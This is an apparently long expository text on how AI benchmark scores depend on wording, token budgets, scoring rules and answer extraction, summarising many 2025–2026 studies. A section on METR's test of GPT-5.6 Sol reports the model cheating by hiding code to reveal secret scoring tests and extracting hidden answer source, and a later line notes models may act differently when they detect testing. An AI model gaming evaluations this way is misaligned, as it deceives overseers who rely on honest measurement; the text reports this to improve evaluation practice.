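Schools and licensing boards have to make this division whenever they adjust an exam for a disabled candidate. Under the American Psychological Association's definition, quoted in *Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing*, an accommodation must make the test accessible without altering the construct. In an example from NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), someone reads the questions on a history exam aloud to a student with a severe visual impairment, which is fair because the exam is about history. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, a review of research on American school assessments, concludes that extra time may be appropriate on a reading test but that reading the text aloud probably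 changes what the test measures. A calculator is harmless in many exams, but the Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use of Test Accommodations* warns that it changes what a test of computational skill measures.

An evaluator of the 400 word problems can sort their conditions in the same way. The table does it for three different claims.

| Condition | "It can do the calculations in school problems" | "It can reason mathematically" | "It gives pupils right answers in our homework app" |
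|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Should not matter | Should not matter, as long as the facts stay the same and clear | Pupils' own wording, spelling mistakes included, belongs to the job |
| Room to write out steps | Should not matter, as in a written exam | Disputed | As the app allows |
| Calculator | Must be absent | Should not matter | As the app allows |
| Time in seconds | Should not matter | Should not matter | Matters, since pupils will not wait long |
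| Token budget | Should not matter once there is enough for the sums | The claim needs to name one | As much as the publisher will pay for |

A calculator invalidates the test for the first claim, makes no difference to the second, and may be an ordinary part of the product for the third. An evaluator who hasn't chosen a claim can't tell whether a score obtained with a calculator is too high.

Writing out steps aids a model's working memory. The instruction in our example asks the model to work through each problem, so it can write down the shopkeeper's daily income before multiplying by the number of days. An evaluator could instead require the final number immediately. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, working memory is a separate capability from reasoning, which is a reason to let the model write out steps and keep memory limits from affecting its reasoning score. But the two are closely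 related in people. The psychologists Kyllonen and Christal asked in the title of a 1990 paper whether reasoning ability is "(little more than) working-memory capacity". If they were right, letting the model write out steps would supply part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

Seconds are a poor measure for another reason. A slow answer from a person may show that the problem was hard for them, but *Position*, in which Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson examine several theories of capability, notes that a model's delay often reflects the hardware, the network and how many other requests the server is handling. The amount of computation a model spends on an answer is closer to a person's thinking time.

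Evaluators usually limit that computation by the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising this limit. On its short hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the leading models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human roughly 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when limited to 50 million. On a set of mathematical and academic questions, performance rose by about 22% when the limit went from 1 million tokens to as many as 5 million. AISI concludes that capability is a curve over computation, and that a score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

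More tokens do not improve performance on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. A school word problem probably needs a few thousand tokens at most, so the token limit would affect our 86% only if the evaluator had set it very low. A claim about mathematical reasoning in general also covers long proofs, so it is incomplete unless it states the token budget.

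### Jo and Wilson's model of a score

Jo and Wilson put this sorting into an equation. They write the score on item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

- φᵢ is the observed score on the item. It is 1 or 0 for a single attempt, or the share of right answers over several.
- θᵢ is the item-level capability, meaning how well the model does on that problem apart from all the influences below. Its average over the items is the model's overall capability.
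- s(xᵢ) is the shift from the phrasing or structure of the item, for example from crates to boxes or from one long sentence to three short ones.
- r(h) is the shift from settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.
- g(c) is the shift from context, such as the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.
- The dots stand for influences that Jo and Wilson do not list.
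- εᵢ is random error, which averages out to zero over many attempts.

Tests for people usually leave out the middle terms and treat everything except ability as random error. Jo and Wilson argue that this fails for AI systems, because a change of phrasing or settings can push the score in a consistent direction. Suppose θᵢ for the shopkeeper problem is 0.80, the benchmark's wording adds 0.10, and the effects of the settings and context cancel out. The average over a thousand attempts will then be close to 0.90, because averaging removes the random error but not the 0.10 added by the wording.

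To recover θᵢ from φᵢ, Jo and Wilson assume that the phrasing shifts average to zero over all natural phrasings of a question, so that the ways of asking about the crates that help the model cancel out those that hurt it.

A benchmark with one wording per item cannot test this assumption. We would see an average of 0.90 on the shopkeeper problem if the capability were 0.80 and the wording added 0.10, or if the capability were 0.95 and the wording subtracted 0.05. Having 400 items may not solve this, because the same few people wrote them all in much the same style, and their wordings may all shift scores in the same direction. If each wording were an independent draw from the natural ones, the shifts would tend to cancel across items.

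Writing more versions of each item helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Jo and Wilson show that with enough rewordings, the average score settles at the capability plus whatever bias the new wordings share. This average is closer to the true capability than the original benchmark score if the new wordings are closer to the natural range than the old ones were. They also say that nobody can know exactly what the natural range is, so in practice their assumption defines a model's capability on an item as its average score over the natural ways of asking. The natural range also depends on the claim, because a twelve-year-old and an accountant would ask about the crates differently.

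### What happened when they changed the phrasing

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four very simple tasks, such as deciding which of two words has more letters, and four harder ones, such as deciding whether an argument is deductively valid. They presented each question in its original wording and in 20 others, drawn at random from about 150 existing ways of presenting each task. They also shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions.

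Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the new wordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied by model. On a task about rhymes, the original wording understated the performance of a Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so no single correction would have fixed the benchmark for all of them. On questions about causation, a smaller model beat a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families on the original wording, but the larger model did better over the new wordings.

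They also measured how far scores on a single question typically fell from that question's average, and found a spread of 10 to 50 points. This figure is harder to interpret. The description of the experiment suggests that the models answered each new wording once, so every score was 0 or 1. A model that gets a question right half the time by chance would then show a spread of 50 points even if the wording had no effect. This problem affects the comparison of averages much less, although that comparison mixes the effect of wording with that of option order.

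Rewording questions may also affect small models more than large ones. Jo and Wilson briefly tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, both strong models in 2025, with five rewordings per question. The differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They call this an initial probe, and newer models may behave differently.

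Jo and Wilson also drew different conclusions from the same answers depending on which theory they used. A plain average gives every item equal weight, whereas item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates an unobserved ability and accounts for item difficulty. One Qwen model was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. In another analysis, Jo and Wilson specified which skills each task requires. Adding world knowledge to the list changed the network around "social reasoning", and the estimates of the models' social reasoning rose markedly because bad film recommendations could now count against world knowledge instead.

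### Best, mean and worst over prompts

Averaging over phrasings is the wrong choice for some claims. For example, the evaluator might run the 400 problems under five instructions and get scores of 78%, 82%, 86%, 88% and 91%, with the model solving 384 problems under at least one instruction and 296 under all five. Each result below correctly summarizes the same 2,000 answers.

| Summary | Result | What it says about the model | A decision that needs it |
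|---|---|---|---|
| Best: right under at least one instruction | 96% | It can be made to solve the problem | Whether a dangerous skill calls for safeguards |
| Mean: average over the instructions | 85% | It usually solves the problem | Whether to offer the model to pupils for practice |
| Worst: right under every instruction | 74% | It solves the problem however one asks, among the ways tested | Whether to let it pay invoices without a check |

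A regulator who asks whether a model can find security holes in software has to consider a determined attacker, who will try many prompts and needs only one to work. An average that includes the failed prompts would understate the danger. The publisher of a mathematics homework app has thousands of pupils who each phrase questions in their own way, so the average over their wordings is close to what it wants to know. A company that lets the model pay invoices unsupervised may lose money on every failure, and it cannot choose how its suppliers word their bills.

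The evaluator could report 91% as the best result, which is the score under the single best instruction and is available to anyone who uses that instruction. The 96% is available only to users who can pick out the right answer from five attempts. A hacker often can, because the attack either works or doesn't, but a pupil who needs the model's help usually can't. The best result over several attempts also rises with the number of attempts, even for a model with no ability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets at least one right answer in 20 attempts on 99.7% of the questions.

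One success that wasn't luck is enough to show that a model can be made to solve a problem, while any number of failures leaves open that a better prompt exists. A single failure refutes the claim that the model always solves it, and success on five wordings is little evidence of success on a sixth. If the evaluator added an instruction so garbled that no one could follow it, the worst-case score would fall close to zero. Evaluators who claim that a model always does something therefore have to specify which prompts they mean. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, a short form published with results, where evaluators state, among other things, which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed.

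### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The scoring rule is also part of the definition. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

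GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal METR's secret scoring tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

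METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

These figures measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon measures whether the model completes a task within the rules, which depends on its tendency to follow them as well as on its skill. A company that wants to hand over programming work needs to know this. If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures whether the model can get the scoring program to accept its work by any means. That would interest someone building a secure test environment, but it is a poor measure of how well the model writes software.

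Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon. The model did not cheat at random, so excluding these attempts was not neutral. An attempt that ended in cheating also does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. To find out, METR would need honest attempts at the same tasks, which it might get by closing the loopholes or changing the instructions.

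METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a change of wording could move the time horizon by several hours without changing the model's programming ability.

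## Testing other wordings, answer formats and scoring methods

The 86% in the constructed example comes from 400 problems with one wording each. An evaluator who wants to know how much the result depends on that wording can take these steps, in this order:

1. Write several new versions of each problem that keep the right answer the same.
2. Have people confirm that it is the same, or have a second model do so and people audit a sample.
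3. Run every problem in every version.
4. Repeat some runs with nothing changed, to see how often the model's answers change by chance.
5. Score all the answers by one method that accepts a right answer in any reasonable form.
6. Read the problems that the model got right in some versions and wrong in others.

The same steps work for the order of the options, the answer format and the instruction.

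### Writing and checking new versions

Suppose one problem reads "A shopkeeper sells 12 crates a day at 5 dollars each. What is her weekly income?" and the answer key has 420. A sound rewording would be "A shop sells 12 crates every day for 5 dollars apiece. How much do they bring in over a week?" A version that ends "How much does she take in a working week?" is faulty, because a reader may count five days and answer 300. The scoring program would mark 300 wrong, and the evaluator would attribute the error to the model instead of the rewording.

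Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, have GPT-4.1-mini reword the questions, for example by reordering clauses or making the tone casual or formal. They discard versions that share more than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then check that each version has the same meaning as the original. When people judged 1,072 pairs of questions, they agreed with this check on 97% to 98% of them.

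Even a few faulty rewordings can noticeably lower the share of problems that a model gets right in every version. If 2% of rewordings are faulty and each of the 400 problems has four, about 31 problems have at least one faulty version. That share could then fall by nearly 8 points, while the average score over all versions would fall by less than 2.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, found a much higher share of faults in part of their own test. They asked models whether statements of mathematical theorems are true. The 103 original statements come from a library of theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified. GPT-4o reworded each one in up to eight ways, such as writing 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, or "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". Rewordings of logical connectives seemed hardest, with an error rate of 22.2%. But when two annotators examined 15 of these rewordings, they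 found 7 faulty. GPT-4o had written "if and only if" for theorems that hold in only one direction, which made the statements false, so a model that answered "false" was right. Without the seven, the error rate is about 11%.

Thomas and Thomas also offer an easy way to find such faults. They flag a rewording if at least six of nine models answer the original correctly but the rewording incorrectly. This check caught all seven faulty rewordings. It can't catch a rewording that changes the meaning but not the correct answer, and it could flag a sound rewording that most models find hard, so someone still has to read the flagged rewordings.

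They then applied the method, with a panel of four models, to MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded maths problems. The method flagged 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because GPT-4o had matched the answer key on those rewordings and other models had not.

### The 400 problems in five wordings

Suppose our evaluator writes and checks four more wordings of every problem. The model gets 344, 340, 336, 344 and 336 problems right under the five wordings, or 86%, 85%, 84%, 86% and 84%. Wording seems to affect the results for individual problems more than it affects these overall scores, which differ by at most two percentage points.

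| Result over the five wordings | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right under all five | 272 | 68% |
| Right under some and wrong under others | 112 | 28% |
| Right under none | 16 | 4% |

For more than a quarter of the problems, whether the model answers correctly depends on which version it gets. Its overall accuracy barely changes because, with each new wording, it fails some problems it had solved and solves about as many that it had failed. From the five accuracies alone, the share of problems solved in all five versions could be anywhere from 25%, if the model never failed the same problem twice, to 84%, if it failed nearly the same problems each time. The evaluator therefore has to run every problem in every version and keep the results for each problem.

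Faghih and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions, or slightly more.

As with the best, mean and worst results over instructions, the three summaries of our example support different claims.

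| Figure | Where it comes from | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,700 right answers out of 2,000 | If someone picks one of these problems and one of these wordings at random, the model will probably be right about 85% of the time |
| 68% | 272 problems right under all five | For about two thirds of these problems, the model was right whichever of the five wordings it got |
| 96% | 384 problems right under at least one | For nearly all of these problems, at least one of the five wordings led to a right answer |

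These figures hold only for the five wordings tested. They do not support the claim that the model can reason mathematically, because all five versions are short stories with one number as the answer. The 16 problems that the model never solved may be beyond it, but the evaluator should check the answer key for those problems before saying so.

### Accessibility profiles

Faghih and colleagues turn this three-way split into a general method. They define the accessibility of a question, *A*, as the probability that the model answers correctly when a reasonable wording is picked at random. They estimate it as the share of tested wordings the model answers correctly, and call a question reliable if that share is 1, absent if it is 0 and brittle if it is in between. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these values across the benchmark.

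The profile gives the chances of success over several wordings. If someone draws *k* wordings of a question at random,

- the chance that the model gets at least one right is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ, and the average of this over all questions is Access@k;
- the chance that it gets all of them right is *A*ᵏ, and the average of this is Reliable@k.

For a question with an accessibility of 0.8, the model has a 99.97% chance of answering at least one of five wordings correctly, but only a 33% chance of answering all five correctly.

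Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. Most were small open models, but several were from OpenAI, up to GPT-5.4-Mini. For the median model, 20% to 24% of questions were brittle on GSM8K, on a set of harder maths problems, and on a test of calls to software tools. The share was 37% on MMLU and 55% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but the models got most of those questions wrong in every wording, so the low share is not evidence of stability.

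Two models with the same average can differ widely in how consistently they succeed. On the tool-calling test, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal mean accessibility, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5. A company whose software acts on every call without checking it should prefer GPT-5.4-Mini, while one that can detect a failed call and try again may do better with Qwen-3 1.7B.

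The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other. Most of these reversals were small. Only eight pairs had a different model leading on each measure by more than 2 points and by more than chance would explain.

The profiles also depend on the wordings tested, typically seven to ten per question, all from one language model or the original benchmark. Real users may phrase the questions differently. Testing more wordings could turn reliable or absent questions into brittle ones but never the reverse, so the brittle shares are probably too low.

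### Separating wording from chance

A model that generates text with some randomness may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the evaluator ran our five wordings with the model's usual randomness, and now runs the original wording five times with the same setting. The model solves 308 problems (77%) every time, 64 sometimes and 28 never. Over the five different wordings, it solved 68% every time. So chance alone makes the model fail at least once on many problems, and changing the wording lowers the share solved every time by roughly another 9 percentage points.

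Faghih and colleagues made this comparison for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five answers per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeats of one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeats. Even with randomness turned off, 0.2% to 4.9% of answers changed between right and wrong when the same wording was run twice, because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic.

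### A 10-point gap and a 32-point gap

Thomas and Thomas ran nine models on 50 of their theorems. DeepSeek V3 judged 96.4% of the statements correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 86.0%. When they counted only theorems that a model got right in every version, DeepSeek V3 scored 82% and Haiku 50%. The gap between the two models was 10 points in accuracy but 32 points in consistency, as if Haiku had an extra weakness that accuracy does not show.

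Much of that is arithmetic. If errors fall at random, a model that is right 96% of the time gets seven versions in a row right 75% of the time, while a model that is right 86% of the time does so only 35% of the time. Thomas and Thomas checked this by randomly shuffling each model's right and wrong marks across all the statements, which keeps its accuracy but breaks any link between versions of the same theorem. The shuffled marks gave a gap of about 40 points, larger than the real one. They conclude that the gap between models follows mostly from the difference in accuracy.

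For a fairer comparison, they used only the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording and left out the rewordings that their check had flagged. Haiku got at least one rewording wrong for 41.9% of these theorems, compared with only 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. This difference can't come from harder theorems that Haiku had already failed in the original wording.

They also asked each question eight times, with some randomness, and called a failure systematic if the model got at most two of the eight answers right. Haiku failed systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it had originally got right, or 37.5% if less consistent failures are included, so chance explains only about 2 percentage points of its result. DeepSeek V3 failed systematically on 4.0%. The other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6%, were between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank with 50 theorems.

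Most of the models behind these figures had to answer "true" or "false" within 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Guessing is right half the time on such a question, so a model may have guessed correctly on some of the theorems it seemed to know. But o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, which could reason at length first, also gave a wrong answer to at least one rewording of 10.0% and 18.4%, respectively, of the theorems they had got right.

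### Order and answer format

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test should not affect a model's score. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but an evaluator can learn most of what is needed from four that put the right answer in each position once. If the model does better when the right answer is A, it favours A, and a benchmark with many A answers will overstate its ability.

The order of worked examples in a prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) arranged the same five examples in five different orders and placed each arrangement before 1,000 MMLU questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across the five orders. Verma tested only one model, so this range is weak evidence about other models.

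Switching from free answers to multiple choice is a bigger change, because an equal score would not show that the capability is the same. Suppose the model can solve 86% of our word problems and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. It will score about 89.5%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right. The usual correction for guessing subtracts 0.25 from the score and divides by 0.75, which gives 86% again. But blind guessing is a rough assumption, because a model can also use the options to catch its mistakes. For example, a model that counts five days in the week and gets 300 may see that 300 is not among the options and try again.

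A model may be able to pick the right answer from the options alone. One check in Song and Park (2026), *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, masks every word of the question and leaves the options in place. If a model still scores well above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, it is using patterns in the options. A high score on the full test would then be poor evidence that it understood the questions.

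### Two ways to score multiple choice

To score a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can let the model write an answer and look for the chosen letter in the text, or calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice. The second method needs no text from the model, but it assumes that the model would give its answer at the point where the evaluator measures the probabilities.

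Verma shows what happens when that assumption fails. In four set-ups, Qwen3-14B answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat format, no worked examples, letter found in the written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat format, five worked examples, letter found in the written answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five worked examples, most probable option | 75.8% |
| Chat format, most probable letter at the very start of the reply | 21.1% |

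In the last set-up, the model did not reliably put its answer letter first, so the probabilities at that position were a poor guide to its answer. The resulting score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so an evaluator should suspect the scoring before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge being tested. The other three scores differ by only 2 points, but this is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

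A similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so there is no standard correction. A 12.6-point drop is also harder to notice than a 56-point drop, because the resulting score can look plausible.

The probabilities a model gives to the answer options depend on how the benchmark's writer phrased each one, even when an evaluator reads them at the right point. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes ParaEval, which paraphrases every option and scores each one by its most probable phrasing. A model that knows the answer should then not be marked wrong because it learned the fact in other words. Paraphrasing the wrong options as well keeps the comparison fair.

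### Instructions and answer extraction

When a model writes free text, a program has to find the answer in it. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three such programs. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser program, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

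In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for problems of this kind in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models trained specifically for cybersecurity, and found 15 types of fault, some of which drastically lowered a model's score.

| What the benchmark's software did | Model | Effect |
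|---|---|---|
| Stopped the output at the first line break, before any answer | Qwen3.6 | Lowered the score by 85.9 points |
| Allowed five tokens when the server required at least 16 | GPT-5.4 | Gave 0.3% instead of 81.4% |
| Required an exact match rather than a response that began with the answer | Primus-Merged | Gave 0.3% instead of 80.0% |
| Left unreadable answers out of the total | Gemma-4 | Gave 100% for two right answers out of 1,000 |

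The program could not read the format of most of Gemma-4's other 998 answers. Counting all 998 as wrong gives a score of 0.2%, which is no better a measure of its knowledge. Gemma-4 got 70.9% with a scoring method that could read its answers.

Instructions also caused problems. One benchmark used a placeholder to show the expected answer format. Some models copied the placeholder or continued the instructions, and others mostly produced nothing. In another benchmark, the instruction was to "select the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggested a single choice. On questions with several right answers, eight models gave only one letter between 10% and 33% of the time, and the benchmark gave no partial credit. It isn't clear whether the models gave single-letter answers because they lacked knowledge or because they followed one of two conflicting instructions.

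These are extreme cases. Among the eight models affected by the choice between answer-extraction programs, the median difference was only 1.3 points. But when Berriche and colleagues reran every benchmark with consistent settings and a language model as judge, all ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some of the settings had several defensible values, so the new ranking isn't necessarily the right one. But the changes show that a claim such as "this model is better at cybersecurity than that one" can depend on the software that scored the models.

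### Reading the answers that change

Our evaluator still has to read the 112 problems on which the model was marked right under some wordings and wrong under others. An answer may have been marked wrong because the rewording was faulty, the original was ambiguous, the answer key had an error, the program failed to recognize a right answer, or the model made a mistake. Only the model's own mistakes count against its mathematical ability. An answer such as "420 dollars" is easy to classify, but others may take longer.

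Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to read, but they raise many false alarms. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. A program with web search checked 998 of them, confirmed 238 errors in the key, and classified the key as correct in 653 cases.

Song and Park replace the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still fail, a person examines the question. The failure does not prove that the question is bad, because the city names may have caused it, as would be likely if, for example, the right answer were also a city.

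### How much is faulty scoring?

Researchers began to study sensitivity to prompt format systematically in 2023 and 2024, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measured how much scores changed. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased prompts for 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the ranking of the models changed too. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that announcements of new models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

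*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from bad scoring. The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. When a program scored Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

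The ranking of four open models also became much more stable across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of competition maths problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were already about as stable as the judge's.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to reason before answering, but scored only the first character of each response. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because responses often began with a word such as "Let" or "First" instead of the answer letter. Searching the same responses for the final answer raised accuracy to 75.5%, and having the models add a final letter to the reasoning they had already written raised it to 80.8%.

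So the objection is right about many of the largest swings in average scores, but it is weaker for individual questions. In Hua and colleagues' own data, one model answered 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates, and people marked the answers. All 12 answers to a question received the same mark for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the competition maths problems and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%.

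Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates have little effect. But it also means that, even with human marking, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, close to the 28% in our constructed example. Some of this inconsistency may be due to chance, though usually little chance variation remains when a model's randomness is turned off, as it was here.

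Bad paraphrases are also only a partial explanation. In *FormInv*, removing them only halved the error rate for connectives. The large difference between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 remained in the later comparison, which used only rewordings that had passed the check. After these corrections, a claim about average accuracy is usually safer than the early studies suggested, but a claim that a model will solve a particular problem however it is worded still needs its own test.

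### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading commercial models from 2025 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each type.

| Model | Paraphrase | Typos, spacing and other changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
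| Six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families | 0 to 1.2 | 7.1 to 9.4 |

Paraphrasing barely affected the average score of any model except GPT-5, so these results are little evidence that newer or stronger models are less affected by it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by tidying their language. The models had to answer with a single letter, and GPT-5 in particular might do better with more room to reason. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from chance.

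The evidence on individual questions is also mixed. In *FormInv*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, failed systematically on 10.6% of the theorems it knew, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, on 8.5%. The difference is well within the margin of error. Faghih and colleagues found clearer gains on GSM8K. In all ten comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model improved more in the share of questions answered reliably than in accuracy. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering had the same effect on GSM8K. But on MMLU it lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.0 points and their share of questions answered reliably by an average of 10.9 points.

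The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors. It is not yet known whether rewording changes fewer of the successors' answers.

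## Testing surrounding text, software and the test setting

An evaluator can change the result without changing the wording of the question. In ordinary use, a question often follows earlier messages or a long document, and the software around the model (the harness) controls how much of that text the model receives. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

An evaluator can test the effects of surrounding text, software and the test setting much as they would test wording, by keeping the model and items fixed, changing one condition, and comparing the results item by item. If a new harness comes with a higher token limit, either change could have raised the score. If the items are also new, the score may have risen because they are easier.

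### Three measures of change

Suppose a model answers each item many times with irrelevant text in front of it and many times without. For item *i*, let δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) summarises these differences over *N* items in three ways.

- The mean signed change is (1/*N*) Σ δᵢ. It equals the change in overall accuracy.
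- The mean absolute change is (1/*N*) Σ |δᵢ|. It counts a rise and a fall of the same size equally. Zhang and colleagues call it instability.
- The mean loss on the worst tenth is the average fall among the 10% of items that fell most. Zhang and colleagues call it worst-tail degradation.

In Reynolds's two-item example, one item improves by .20 and the other deteriorates by .20. The mean signed change is (.20 − .20)/2 = 0, but the mean absolute change is (.20 + .20)/2 = .20.

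The third measure shows whether the losses fall on a few items. Here are three constructed results for 100 items, all with the same overall accuracy before and after.

| What happens to the 100 items | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change | Mean loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 rise by .20 and 50 fall by .20 | 0 | .20 | .20 |
| 90 rise by .10 and 10 fall by .90 | 0 | .18 | .90 |

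The last two rows have similar absolute changes, but in the last row the model goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong on ten items. A company that relies on the model for one of those items would care much more about the .90 than about the .18.

None of the three measures detects a failure that occurs both with and without the added text. As Reynolds points out, a model that fails the same ten items in both conditions has a change of zero on each of those items. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy alongside the measures of change.

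Chance also inflates two of the measures. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item and answers it 20 times under each condition, the two shares of correct answers will differ by about .13 on average, even if the added text has no effect. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulate experiments in which both sets of answers come from the runs without added text, then subtract the average simulated result from the measured one. Some items fall in the worst tenth only through bad luck, so they also use half the answers to pick the worst items and the other half to measure how far their scores fell.

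### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions). They made ten texts of random strings of three to eight letters, each text about 21,000 characters long, to add in a separate message before the question. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts. Models answered without reasoning first, or with the least reasoning their settings allowed.

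The table gives four of the 32 results, in percentage points after the correction for chance.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change | Mean loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
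| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA Diamond | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better overall with meaningless text in front of the questions, but lost more than 20 points on its worst tenth. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that did no reasoning. GPT-4.1 also looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam, but it got only 3.8% of the questions right to begin with.

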